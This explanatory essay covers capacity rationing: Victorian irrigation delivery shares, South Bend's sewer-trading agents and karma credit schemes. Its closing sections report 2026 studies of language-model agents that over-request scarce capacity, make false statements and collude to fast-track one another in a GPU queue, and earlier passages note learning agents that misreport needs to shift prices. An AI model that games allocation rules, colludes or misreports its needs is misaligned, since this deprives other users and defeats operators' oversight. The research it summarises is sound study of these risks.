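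Goulburn-Murray Water's *Loddon Valley Irrigation Area delivery system map* (2025) shows that the main channel to Boort can carry 3,200 ML a day near its start but only about 550 where it reaches the Loddon River. Farms beyond the river hold delivery shares of 710 ML a day. Dams on the Loddon can make up the difference only when they have enough water.

### Why a larger order does not help

The rationing rule has two settings, the length of a cycle and a percentage:

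$$\text{ration} = \text{delivery share} \times \text{days in the cycle} \times \text{percentage}.$$

Goulburn-Murray Water's *Rationing cycle explanation* gives the example of a 10-day cycle at 120%, which allows 12 ML for each 1 ML a day of delivery share. The operator used the same settings in 2025.

Suppose two farms each have a share of 2 ML a day, so each has a ration of 24 ML. The first needs 20 ML and orders 20. The second needs 40 ML and gets 24 whether it orders 40 or 400. This works like the uniform rule, except that the cap depends on the farm's share. In 2025 the online ordering system blocked orders that broke the rationing rules. Taking the water anyway can lead to prosecution.

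The rule also avoids a weakness of per-claimant caps, which give two caps to a user counted as two claimants. Delivery shares belong to the land, so a farmer who splits a property in two also splits its share.

Farmers could still try to acquire a larger share before a shortage, but they would pay higher fixed charges every year, even when they took no water. Goulburn-Murray Water's *Delivery share trading rules* also limit purchases by land area. A purchase cannot take a property above 0.1 ML a day per hectare, so a 100-hectare farm cannot buy more share once it holds 10 ML a day.

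The rations can add up to more than the channel can carry, though. If every farm beyond the Loddon had used its full 120%, they would have needed 852 ML a day from a channel that carries about 550. The percentage was workable only if many farmers ordered less than their ration or got water from elsewhere. If orders do exceed the channel's capacity, the operator can still delay or reduce individual orders. Google's quotas rely on a similar assumption that many users will not take their full share.

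### The crop that needs water today

In the example, the second farm might lose a crop because it is 16 ML short, while the first waters pasture that could wait a week. This difference doesn't affect their rations, which depend only on their shares. Goulburn-Murray Water's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) explains that customers who pay more for water don't get priority, because access depends on the delivery share at each outlet. The one exception is water for households and livestock, which rationing doesn't affect.

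Al and Barb Bear, who farm near Boort, wrote to politicians that local irrigators would not be able to finish the season's watering and would lose money on livestock and winter crops, according to the Loddon Herald's *Pressure on GMW to fix channel flows*. Nearly all of the 33 customers who answered the operator's survey reported significant disruption, but they were only about 9% of those rationed, and the worst affected may have been the most likely to reply.

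Rationing may also influence what farmers plant. *Water Allocation, Crop Choice, and Priority Services* (Salanié and Zaporozhets, 2021) shows that when the water supply is uncertain, uniform rationing leads farmers to take too much risk, which makes shortages more frequent and severe. The paper proposes priority classes instead. Delivery shares should weaken this effect, because a farmer who switches to a crop that needs more water gets no larger ration. But the extra demand still makes rationing start sooner for the neighbours. The Bears worried about this as olive groves and summer crops spread through the district, and Goulburn-Murray Water has no power to tell farmers what to grow.

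### Moving capacity between farms

In principle, a farmer in need could get a neighbour's unused share under the conditions in Goulburn-Murray Water's *Delivery share information*. The operator must check that the channel can carry the water to the new location. It aims to decide within 10 business days, which is longer than a 10-day rationing cycle. It charges $285 but waived the fee during the 2025 rationing. The transfer is permanent, and a farmer who wants the share back must apply again and may not get it.

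At a public meeting before the rationing, Colin Fenton, a veteran irrigator, said that farmers would be better off leaving their shares alone (the Loddon Herald's *Water ration threat to efficiency*). I find it hard to disagree, since few people would permanently give up capacity to help a neighbour through one dry month.

Even a farmer with spare capacity elsewhere on the same property may have trouble using it, because rations apply to each outlet separately. Customers asked why rations couldn't apply to the whole farm, and the operator has promised a long-term review.

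Lower Murray Water, which serves irrigators farther down the Murray, has a quicker method. Its *Capacity sharing for district irrigators* describes two stages. Irrigators can first order up to their delivery share for the week. In the 48 hours before delivery, anyone can order the remaining capacity, even beyond their share. Nobody has to sell anything or prove a need, and a farmer cannot take a neighbour's delivery share by ordering early.

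The first trial, in the 2020–21 season, covered 58 irrigators on an overcommitted channel. The *Delivery Share Review* (2022) by DELWP, the state department then responsible for water, reports that all of them could take water at the rate set by their share throughout the trial. The operator extended the trial to 180 customers the next season. However, if the leftover capacity goes to whoever orders first, a controller that checks the ordering page every few seconds will get the capacity before a farmer who is out in a field, even if the farmer needs it more.

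DELWP also reported that nearly all trades in delivery shares in Lower Murray Water's districts had been priced at $0. Some owners are probably glad to give their shares away, because a permanent share carries annual charges and surrendering one can cost as much as ten times the annual fee. The $0 price therefore doesn't mean that capacity is worthless in a dry week. A share that farmers could lease for a season would be more useful here. DELWP's *Delivery Share Review* (2018) proposed one, and four years later Lower Murray Water was still exploring the idea with its customers.

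During the 2025 rationing, an irrigator, Tony Sawers, proposed an improvised solution, which was to let farmers who owned water in the Loddon's dams use it on top of their ration. If a farmer west of the river orders 10 ML of Loddon water, the operator releases it from the Loddon dams, and it never passes through the congested channel. If the farmer is east of the river, the operator delivers 10 ML from the channel and releases 10 ML from the Loddon dams to replace it for the farms farther west. The proposal got more water to some farms without taking any from the others, though only people with rights to Loddon water could use it.

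### Whether farmers order too much

Orders for water in the Loddon Valley rose before the rationing. Goulburn-Murray Water received 374 orders for 8,153 ML in two weeks of February 2025, up from 308 orders for 6,138 ML a year earlier, according to the Loddon Herald's *Fee reprieve if rationing starts* (2025). The average order grew by about 9%, from 20 to 22 ML. Farmers who expected rationing had a reason to order early and to order more, but the season was also much drier, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

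Farmers can still order more water than they need, as long as they stay within their ration. A farm that needs 20 ML can order 24 in case the weather turns hot, and on an open channel it can usually change the order at 15 minutes' notice. This flexibility resembles the generous cancellation terms that encouraged retailers to inflate their orders. Lower Murray Water has a compliance category called "ordered not used" for this kind of over-ordering.

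Some irrigators order water in good faith, then leave it unused because it rains. *Causes and Consequences of Unutilised Irrigation Orders in the Central River Murray* linked unused orders to rainfall, to the volume of orders placed days in advance and to unused orders the day before. A controller with a good weather forecast could reduce this waste if its owner had some reason to care about unused capacity.

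### Sewers that buy and sell capacity

Lower Murray Water reassigns spare capacity over two days, but a sewer system in a storm has to do so within minutes. South Bend, Indiana, a city of about 100,000 people, has used software agents to reassign sewer capacity since 2012.

South Bend's older sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipes. Trunk lines from each neighbourhood meet a main sewer along the river, called an interceptor, which leads to the treatment plant. In heavy rain the trunk lines bring more than the plant can treat, and the excess goes into the river untreated. Lemmon, Wan and Li (2008), in *Interim Technical Report on CSOnet Distributed Control Algorithm*, explain that South Bend originally controlled the overflow with a fixed depth threshold at each junction. Water below the threshold went into the interceptor, and water above it went into the river. Engineers had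 set the thresholds for the worst possible storm, so in an ordinary storm one junction could spill sewage while the interceptor still had room.

The city installed a network of more than 120 sensors in 2008. They mainly report water levels, which a pressure sensor can measure cheaply, whereas turbulence makes sewer flow hard to measure. In 2012 the city added nine extra pipes with valves, according to GX Contractor's *Project Profile*, and agents that trade the interceptor's capacity.

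Montestruque (2018) describes the design in *Intelligent Urban Watersheds*. Montestruque ran EmNet, the company that built the system with the city and the University of Notre Dame. Upstream agents buy from downstream agents. In one illustration, a treatment plant with plenty of room charges $1 a litre, a half-full storage tank charges $2 and a plant with high flows charges $5. The software uses these prices to determine where the water should go, and no money changes hands.

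At each junction, the agent compares the flow in its trunk line, $Q_{\text{trunk}}$, with the capacity it has obtained in the interceptor, $\bar{Q}$. Without storage, the overflow is

$$Q_{\text{overflow}} = \max(Q_{\text{trunk}} - \bar{Q},\; 0).$$

The agents try to minimise overflow without sending the plant more than it can take. The river also counts as a seller of capacity, and its price has to be high because it always has room and the agents would otherwise use it first.

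Montestruque doesn't give the formula for a bid, but a simplified example shows how prices can control a valve. Suppose three trunk lines have a total of 100 million gallons a day to send to a plant with room for 60 million. Each line's agent will pay up to one point per unit for every 10% of its pipe that is full, and discharging to the river costs 10 points.

| Trunk line | How full | Flow arriving | Highest bid | Capacity bought |
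|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 40 | 9 | 40 |
| B | 50% | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 20% | 30 | 2 | 0 |

At a price of 1 point, all three bid, so the price rises. Above 2 points C drops out, which leaves A and B bidding for 70. At 5 points, the most B will bid, B takes the remaining 20. A's valve then opens to admit its full flow, B's opens partway, and C's closes so that C's mostly empty pipe can store water. As C fills, its bid rises until it outbids B. When the storm passes, the price falls and all three can drain.

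### What happened to the overflows

Montestruque's slides give South Bend's overflow volume and rainfall for every year from 2005 to 2017. The table averages them, leaving out 2008 and 2012, when the city was installing equipment.

| Period | Equipment | Overflow per year (million gallons) | Rain per year (inches) | Overflow per inch of rain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2005–2007 | Fixed thresholds | 1,599 | 39 | 41 |
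| 2009–2011 | Sensors | 963 | 36 | 27 |
| 2013–2017 | Sensors and trading | 568 | 45 | 13 |

Overflow per inch of rain fell by about 69% in total. It had already fallen by a third before any agent traded, perhaps because the sensors showed the city where pipes were blocked or badly adjusted. The remaining overflow per inch then fell by half after trading began. The wettest years provide the strongest evidence. In 2008, 48 inches of rain led to 2,054 million gallons of overflow, while in 2017, 59 inches led to 612 million.

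These figures cover one city and come from the company that sold it the system, and there is no similar city without agents to compare it with. Annual rainfall is also a poor measure of how hard it rained, and other work on the sewers may have helped. Still, in August 2021 federal and state agencies accepted a revised plan built around the technology. City officials expected it to save $437 million over 17 years, as StateScoop's *South Bend, Indiana, finalizes 'smart sewer' plan after 5 years of retooling* (2021) reported.

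### If neighbouring towns owned the agents

South Bend owns every sensor, valve and agent in the system, so nobody would gain from a false report. If C's agent reported that its nearly empty pipe was nearly full, it would win capacity from A and B, and the city would spill more sewage into the same river. The city still has to worry about mistakes, since a sensor stuck at 90% would have the same effect.

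Now suppose that A, B and C are separate towns, and each is fined for its own overflows. C gains by falsely reporting that its pipe is 90% full. Bids are free, so C bids 9 points and competes with A for the plant's whole capacity, while B gets none. B would soon learn to bid 9 too, and the bids would no longer show which pipe was fullest.

The towns could pay in real money, at a dollar a point. If C lied, it would then pay $9 for capacity worth $2 to it. But B would have a reason to underclaim. If it bid $3 instead of $5, it would still outbid C and get its 20 units, and the price for everyone would drop to $3. B would save $40 but would risk misjudging C's bid and getting nothing. The towns could remove this incentive by charging each one for what its use costs the others. B would then pay $2 a unit, the value of that capacity to C, whether it bid $3 or $5. Neither pricing rule would help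 a town too poor to bid, for which credits might work better than money.

A joint authority could also own the level sensors, so that no town could falsify a reading. But a town could still raise the actual water level. If C left its storage tank empty and let its pipe fill, the sensor would correctly read 90%, much as Lincoln's meter correctly recorded the extra power Lincoln bought to raise its baseline.

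If each town instead owned a fixed share of 20 of the plant's 60 units, C could lease its 20 to A for the night. A would have 40, B 20 and C none, the same division as in the honest market, and C would be paid for storing its water. C wouldn't need to convince anyone that its pipe was full, and B would be sure of its 20 units whatever the others said. C might demand nearly $9 a unit and lose the deal, so some capacity could go unused. Farmers in Victoria hold fixed shares like these but have no overnight lease.

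I found no sewer market in which the agents belong to rival owners. *OpenStormDetroitDynamics LIFT Submission* describes a similar design for the Great Lakes Water Authority, which serves the Detroit region, and estimates from simulations that it could prevent up to 100 million gallons of overflow in a storm. A single authority would run the controls there too.

### Automation and AI

The Australian operators' pages from 2025 and 2026 describe remote-controlled gates, online orders and fixed rules, and do not mention AI. South Bend's system comes closer to using AI. By 2018, Montestruque's company was training a model on 15 weeks of sewer data to forecast flows, though forecasting is a much narrower task than deciding what to claim.

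If a city replaced such agents with AI that learns from rewards, owning them all would not be enough to make their claims accurate. Google owned all its programs, but its teams overstated the priority of their calls for years because each team wanted its own calls to be fast. An agent rewarded for keeping its own pipe from overflowing has the same incentive to exaggerate as a separate town. The city could instead reward every agent for reducing the total overflow. Each agent would then have less reason to exaggerate, but it would learn more slowly, because most changes in the total would come from the rain and the other agents' actions.

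## Credit budgets for repeated claims

Towns that share a treatment plant would compete for its capacity in every heavy storm, so a town could get priority in one storm by giving up priority in later ones, instead of paying money. Each town would have a credit budget, a limited number of credits that it could spend only on claiming priority. A town that claimed urgency in every storm would run out of credits however rich it was, and its neighbours could then outbid it when its own streets were about to flood.

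Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, call such credits karma. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Every user has a balance of credits, which other users cannot see.
2. When users compete for the same capacity, each submits a sealed bid no larger than its balance.
3. The highest bidder gets the capacity. A coin toss settles ties.
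4. The winner pays its bid, and the payment goes back to the users, so the total number of credits stays the same.

Suppose pumping stations A, B and C share a power line that can run only one of them during a shortage. Each starts with 9 credits, and all three, including the winner, get an equal part of every payment.

| Round | Urgent | Bids (A, B, C) | Winner pays | Balances afterwards (A, B, C) |
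|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6, 1, 3 | A pays 6 | 5, 11, 11 |
| 2 | Nobody | 1, 9, 3 | B pays 9 | 8, 5, 14 |
| 3 | C | 1, 1, 6 | C pays 6 | 10, 7, 10 |
| 4 | A and B | 9, 7, 1 | A pays 9 | 4, 10, 13 |

B overclaimed in round 2. Nobody checked its claim or fined it, but in round 4, when B really needed power, it had only 7 credits and A had 10. If B had bid 1 in round 2, C would have won that round with its bid of 3. B would then have entered round 4 with 14 credits against A's 8, and could have won.

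A won round 4 because it had more credits, though, and B's need may have been greater.

### Why users save their credits

A single round gives users no reason to limit their claims. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 theorem about one-off choices without money. If users may have any preferences over three or more possible outcomes, an efficient rule that never rewards lying has to pick a user at random and give that user what it wants, regardless of urgency. The theorem does not apply to the uniform rule because that rule considers only how much each user wants.

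Two rounds are enough to change this. In an example from the same paper, a motorway's fast lanes have room for half the drivers, and each driver has one token to use on either of two days. On each day a driver is equally likely to have low urgency $u_l$ or high urgency $u_h$. Take a driver with low urgency on the first day, and assume the case in which saving is least attractive, where nobody else uses a token that day and everyone does the next. Using the token at once is worth $u_l$. Saving it gives a one-in-two chance of a place on a day when the average urgency is $(u_l+u_h)/2$, so saving is better if

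$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{u_l+u_h}{2} > u_l, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad u_h > 3u_l.$$

If an urgent trip matters five times as much as an ordinary one, the driver should save the token whatever other drivers do. If it matters only twice as much, saving is still best as long as the others also keep their tokens for urgent trips.

### What happens over many rounds

The 2022 model repeats a contest in which two users drawn at random from a very large population compete for one unit of capacity. The loser suffers a loss equal to its current urgency, which in the main case is usually 1 and occasionally 10. In that case, users often know in advance that an urgent contest is coming. Each user counts a loss in its next contest as $\alpha$ times the same loss now, so $\alpha$ measures its patience.

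Elokda and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium in which no user can do better by bidding differently and the distribution of balances stays constant. They leave open whether it is the only one and whether users would learn to reach it. They compute an equilibrium for $\alpha = 0.98$ and an average of 10 credits per user. In that equilibrium, users bid little in ordinary contests and more in urgent ones, and a user with few credits bids nothing if it expects an urgent contest soon.

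In simulations of 200 patient users, each in 1,000 contests, the results came close to those of a planner who knows everyone's urgency and always serves the more urgent user. Access was also much more even than under the planner, who ignores who won before. An equilibrium has been proved to exist, but the closeness to the planner is a numerical result for the cases simulated.

Users with $\alpha = 0$ care only about the current contest, so they bid everything they have. A controller would do the same if its owner rewarded it only for today's results. The outcome then depends heavily on who receives the winner's payment. If the winner pays the loser directly, a user with 10 credits who beats one with 6 ends with 0, and the loser ends with 16. Every such contest merges two balances into one, until a single user holds all the credits and coin tosses decide everyone else's contests. If all users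 share the payment instead, the winner soon has some credits again.

Sharing did better at every level of patience in the simulations, but the difference was small among patient users. Paying the loser means nobody has to collect and redistribute credits. But it also rewards users for entering contests they don't mind losing, so a controller could enter one just to be outbid.

When half the users had an $\alpha$ of 0.7 and the other half were more patient, with an $\alpha$ of 0.99, the patient half built up larger balances and won somewhat more often. A tax of $0.005k^2$ on a balance of $k$ credits, with the proceeds shared equally among all users, evened this out. The tax takes 0.5 credits from a balance of 10 and 2 from a balance of 20.

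Some of the model's assumptions suit cars at a junction better than pumping stations. The model assumes that each user's urgency varies independently, but a flood makes many users urgent at once. It also assumes that losing a contest doesn't affect later urgency, but a pumping station that loses today will have an emptier tank tomorrow, and so a more urgent need. Its credit balance will also have grown, but perhaps not fast enough to keep up with that need.

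### Users that are always urgent

Karma doesn't give more capacity to users that need it more often. In one simulation, 10% of users had urgent needs half the time, and the rest had them a tenth of the time. The users with frequent urgent needs won 68% of their contests under the planner but only 44% under karma. A dialysis centre that was in danger in every outage would be at the same disadvantage.

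Elokda and colleagues defend this kind of result with a measure called Nash welfare, and report that karma equilibria maximise it in many settings. It multiplies the users' gains together:

$$\prod_i \left(\bar r_i - \bar r_i^{\,0}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is user $i$'s average benefit, $\bar r_i^{\,0}$ is what it would get without the scheme, and $w_i$ is a weight, normally 1. If a user multiplies all its stated urgencies by ten, its gain is ten times as large under every possible allocation, so the exaggeration doesn't change which allocation is best.

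But a real difference in the scale of users' needs has no effect either. If a clinic and a car wash have urgent days equally often, and each needs power five times as badly on those days as on ordinary ones, the scheme treats them alike. It compares a user's need today with the same user's need on other days, so it doesn't measure how critical the user is. Weights can correct for this, as the paper suggests for emergency care givers, but somebody has to decide what they should be.

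### Four hundred people bidding for priority

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested the scheme in an online experiment with 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants played 50 rounds in groups of 20, with a new, anonymous opponent each time. Each person started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. They had ten seconds to bid, and winning a round added their urgency to a score that determined their bonus pay.

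The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each. Low urgency was always worth 1 point. Depending on the version, high urgency was worth 5 points and came up half the time, or was worth 9 points and came up a quarter of the time. Some versions let participants bid any amount they had, while the others let them bid only nothing or half their balance.

In 19 of the 20 groups, the total score was higher than coin tosses would have produced on average. The results ranged from a loss of 0.9% to a gain of 17.3%. The median group gained about 5% when high urgency was common and 9% when it was rare. If the more urgent person had won every time, the expected gains would have been 33% and 50%, so the median gains were less than a fifth of what was possible.

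The better-scoring half of participants gained 24% to 32% on average, depending on the version. The other half did about as well as the lower half would have with coin tosses. Only the bottom tenth did clearly worse than the bottom tenth under coin tosses, and it was largely people who had stopped playing, for whom the software bid zero. The researchers had planned to measure fairness by how widely the scores spread, but dropped that measure afterwards because it would rate a scheme in which everyone does equally badly as fairer than one in which everyone does better by different amounts.

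Participants tended to bid too much when their need wasn't urgent. This overclaiming didn't clearly hurt them, and several of the top scorers did it. Bidding too little when the need was urgent was more damaging. People whose bids differed from the equilibrium by one credit on average still got nearly the full benefit.

Practice or training may help a lot. In a further test, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants in the same version. Bidding either nothing or half the balance worked about as well as free bidding, which suggests that a control room may not need a complicated form. Elokda and colleagues also propose that a person decide whether to claim and software calculate the bid.

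A simpler budget gives each user a fixed number of urgent claims, for example 12 in 50 rounds. The researchers simulated this with users who claimed as truthfully as the budget allowed. Even when the researchers deliberately based the number on the wrong frequency of urgency, the scheme achieved about half of the possible gain, more than the participants achieved with karma. The comparison favours the fixed budget because simulated users don't get distracted. A fixed budget also needs an end date, and a user that uses all its claims early has none left until new ones are issued.

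Software can avoid many human bidding errors, but it can also learn to manipulate the scheme. In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) simulated agents that learned by trial and error over games of 1,000 rounds. The planner used internal prices to stay within its limits and updated them after every round. The agents learned to misreport their needs because their reports could change later prices. To counter this, the planner froze prices for blocks of rounds, made some allocations at random and charged for capacity. Dai and colleagues' guarantees do not apply to karma because their scheme charges money. Still, an operator that adjusts its credit rules after every shortage could give learning controllers a similar incentive to misreport.

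### Food banks that bid with shares

Food banks in the United States already use a scheme like this to divide donated food. Elokda and colleagues, drawing on work by Prendergast, describe how the food banks bid for donations with credits called "shares". The highest bidder pays its bid, and at the end of each day the system returns the collected shares to the food banks. The scheme led food banks to participate actively and made donations move more freely.

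The food banks' partners preferred this simple auction to more elaborate ones because it was transparent. Credits also suit this setting because donations keep arriving every day. A food bank that loses one truckload can bid for another, but a pumping station that loses power during a flood may not get another chance.

### Getting back what a user has lent

Credits can also record loans. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies users, such as organisations that share computers or members of a local electricity grid, who each put a fixed share of capacity into a common pool.

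Suppose three users contribute one unit each per round. A and B want 2 units in each of three rounds. C wants nothing in the first two rounds and 6 units in the third. A rule based only on current demand gives A and B 4 units each in total and C only 1, although C lent its unit to them twice. Zahedi and Freeman's rule, LendRecoup, gives C a credit for every unit it lends. After two rounds, C has 2 credits and the others owe 1 each. C therefore gets all 3 units in the last round, and everyone finishes with a total of 3.

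The rule guarantees a user with demand $d$, share $e$ and balance $c$ at least

$$\min\bigl(d,\; e+\min(0,c)\bigr).$$

A user with no debts can always have its own share. In the last round, A had a share of 1 and a balance of −1, so its guarantee had fallen to zero.

Zahedi and Freeman also prove that a rule which treats users anonymously and repays lenders in this way cannot be both efficient and proof against lying, because a user can gain by underclaiming. In their five-round example, a user that needs 1 unit in the first round reports that it needs nothing. It goes without that unit but receives 1.5 more units later. Under LendRecoup, no user can gain from a lie in the same round, so a liar has to predict later demand, which a controller with good forecasts might manage.

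They tested the rule on demand records from a Google computing cluster, with 50 users and 500 rounds in each simulation. Nobody did worse than with its own share alone. Under two rules that favour whoever has received least so far, about 36% of users did worse, and the worst-off lost about 4%. (One of those two rules is also called Karma, but its users do not bid.)

### Moderate shortages suit credits best

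In simulations by Salamat and colleagues, exaggeration did the most damage at intermediate scarcity, and the planner still lost 34.0% when supply was 60% of expected demand. The simulations cover claims about quantity rather than urgency, and each of the three users makes only one claim. Moderate shortages are probably also more common than disasters, so users would make competing claims often enough for credits to keep their value. An operator could use credits in moderate shortages and switch to fixed caps in the deepest ones, where users gain less from a large claim.

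An operator that asks only once can sometimes do better by leaving a gap in the amounts it offers than by setting a cap. Suppose, scaling up the paper's example, that a user may need as much as 1,000 kilowatts, and the operator offers any amount up to 71 kilowatts, or exactly 176. A user that needs 120 must choose between too little and too much. If each surplus kilowatt harms it ten times as much as a useful one helps, it takes 71. Only users that need more than about 167 take 176. This menu scored 0.37 on the planner's fairness measure, compared with 0.35 for the best cap.

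The gap needs no credits, but it works only if surplus capacity is a burden to the controller that holds it. A controller that can reserve 176 kilowatts and leave some unused without penalty would take the larger amount. Even the best truthful rules recovered only part of the loss from exaggeration. With a low penalty for surplus, these rules improved the score by an average of 12 percentage points when needs varied little and 8 points when needs varied a lot.

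### One disaster in twenty years

A saved credit is worth only what it can buy later. If a company discounts the future by 7% a year and shortages come every month, its $\alpha$ is about 0.99, at which karma works well. California went 19 years between outages caused by supply shortages. At the same discount rate, $\alpha$ would be 0.28, and a user would have little reason to save credits. If nobody expects another shortage, everyone bids all their credits, and the operator learns only who has the largest balance.

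One reply is to use the same credits for everyday congestion, so that they never lose their value. Elokda and colleagues suggest that a city could combine resources such as electricity and transport in one scheme. But then credits spent on everyday convenience affect safety in an emergency. A company that spent its credits on fast vehicle charging in spring could have none left for its pumps in a summer flood, and a user that had been idle for months could outbid it.

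### An empty balance in real danger

A user may run out of credits by overclaiming or by having several real emergencies in a row. The people who depend on it are in the same danger in both cases.

The operator can guarantee every user a minimum amount, or floor. If three users share 100 kilowatts and each has a floor of 20, they bid for the remaining 40. But a floor of 20 kilowatts doesn't help a station whose pump needs 50 to start, and users with no urgent need can claim their floors too. LendRecoup guarantees a floor only to users without large debts, who are less likely to need it.

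Borrowing helps an urgent user outbid one that isn't urgent, but it helps less when both are urgent. In round 4 of the first example, B had 7 credits and A had 10. If each could borrow 5, B could bid 12, but A could bid 15 and would still win. A user that expects to close, or expects the operator to forgive its debt after a disaster, also has a strong reason to borrow as much as it can.

The operator can instead keep some capacity out of the bidding and give it to users in danger. Holding back 10 of 100 kilowatts deepens every shortage for the bidders, and the reserve may go unused most of the time. The operator also has to decide which claims of danger to believe, the problem California had with its blackout exemptions.

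### Several accounts and people without any

The 2022 model gives each user one account. If B opens a second account in the pumping example, there are four accounts, and B receives half of every payment instead of a third. B also gets another 9 starting credits if the operator gives them to every new account. A ban on transferring credits doesn't prevent this, because B can bid from whichever account has more credits.

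The operator can link each account to a verified meter or grid connection. It then has to register users before the emergency, so a field hospital that opens during a flood would start without an account. One account per connection also gives a large hospital the same budget as a small shop, unless the operator adjusts budgets for size.

Patients and householders have no credit accounts. A water company bids according to its own losses from an outage, which may be much smaller than the losses to the people it supplies. If the company saves its credits for a profitable customer, the households that lose water cannot outbid it.

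Giving larger budgets to users that protect many people would help. If a clinic has a weight of 3 and two shops have a weight of 1 each, the clinic gets 6 of every 10 credits the operator shares out. The clinic can then claim priority more often, but its manager still decides when. But the operator has to choose the weights before the shortage, and an owner who exaggerates at registration to get a higher weight would benefit in every later shortage.

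## How AI agents behave when capacity is scarce

Most of the evidence so far comes from people, companies and ordinary software. In 2026, several research groups tested AI agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, in simulations with too little capacity for everyone. Some agents requested too much, some made false statements, and some left capacity they needed unused. These failures can occur separately. For example, an agent can tell the truth about its needs and still help overload a power line, in which case checking its claims would not help.

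### Requests that exceed capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 games in which three or four agents shared one or two units of capacity. Each game lasted 30 to 100 rounds, and in each round every agent decided whether to request a unit. The agents could not communicate, but they knew the capacity, the number of players and the total requests in recent rounds. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and total requests stayed within capacity, or if it held back and the others' requests exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

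The study compared the agents with players that choose at random. If four players share two units and each requests a unit half the time, their requests match the capacity on average, but three or four players request at once and exceed it in 5 out of 16 rounds (31%). Groups of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%.

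Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap. The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with their data on individual agents. With four agents and two units, every overload involves at least three agents, so the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model, four-player games in a group of 42 that took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average. Even if the other 23 members never took part in one, the average for those 20 agents could not exceed 48%. If the 72.5% and 21% figures describe the same games, at least one is wrong.

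The instructions had a clearer effect. Mori and Johnson gave every agent the same personality in games with one unit and three agents, all using the larger models.

| Personality in the instructions | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---:|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Random players that match their requests to capacity would overload this system in 26% of rounds. The scoring explains some of the overloads above that rate, because random players would score the most points by requesting half the time, which causes overloads in 50% of rounds. Three of the four groups overloaded the system even more often than that. An owner could therefore cause overloads just by telling a controller to be optimistic, without asking it to exaggerate.

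Mori and Johnson put another 38 of their 154 agents in a group that requested a unit in only a fifth of rounds. Their longest waits for a unit averaged 74 rounds, and three agents got nothing in 100 rounds. A pumping station with such a controller could run dry without causing an overload that would alert the operator.

### When similar agents act together

Controllers that use the same model may also make their requests at the same moment. Suppose $N$ agents each request one unit with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is $\rho$. Mori and Johnson show that the variance of total demand is

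$$N p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

If 100 controllers each request 1 MW half the time, the average total is 50 MW. When they choose independently, the standard deviation is 5 MW and the total exceeds 60 MW about 2% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of controllers' requests raises the standard deviation to 16.5 MW, and the total then exceeds 60 MW about a quarter of the time, assuming a roughly bell-shaped distribution. An operator who looks only at average demand would miss this increased risk, because the average is still 50 MW.

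The agents in Mori and Johnson's own games with identical personalities made nearly uncorrelated choices, so the main problem was probably that they requested capacity too often. Three independent agents that each request a unit 80% of the time will overload a one-unit system in 90% of rounds.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied correlation more directly, using seven agents built on very small models such as GPT-2. Each model predicted the next number in a list of recent demand totals, without reasoning about capacity, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability of requesting a unit. Johnson varied whether the models differed, whether the agents adjusted their behaviour after each round, and whether they formed groups.

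When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the simplest version caused the fewest overloads. Above that level, varied models that learned brought overloads close to zero. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use "identical cheap firmware".

That advice goes further than the experiment supports. Johnson calls the simplest version identical models, but it is a set of independent coin flips, with the odds set to match capacity. Setting those odds requires knowing the capacity and the number of agents, and the agents knew neither. When Johnson modelled identical agents that learned, they caused the most overloads under scarcity, because all seven could end up acting together. The result is therefore not a good reason for an operator to install the same AI model in every controller.

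With a single unit, the most elaborate version overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% for coin flips. Johnson reports that some agents "won" 84% of the time, but the scoring also rewarded agents for holding back during an overload. Using the unit could account for an agent's wins in at most 8.5% of rounds, so most of these wins came from holding back.

Grouping the agents reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there were two units, because two opposing groups of three cannot all claim capacity at once, as seven agents acting together can. However, Johnson's code created the groups, and the paper does not establish whether agents would form them unprompted.

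### Paying for a place in the queue

Agents may also take more than their share by exploiting priority rules. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents competed for a limited supply of cheap GPU time and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Two agents could fast-track each other without explicit agreement and repeatedly delay the rest, some of which never finished their jobs. Warnings to behave fairly often didn't stop this while the rules still rewarded it. The study also varied the fee, which an operator could do too.

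In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested a different way of charging for capacity, using agents based on Gemini Pro. They used proportional rationing in which each agent paid what it bid and received a share of capacity equal to its share of the total amount bid.

Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. If both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5 after paying its bid. Neither can do better by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the net gain rises to 0.9. Yao and colleagues found that agents told to consider only the current round settled at the higher bids. When the prompt explained the benefit of lowering bids together and suggested how to signal cooperation, the agents moved to low bids over ten rounds.

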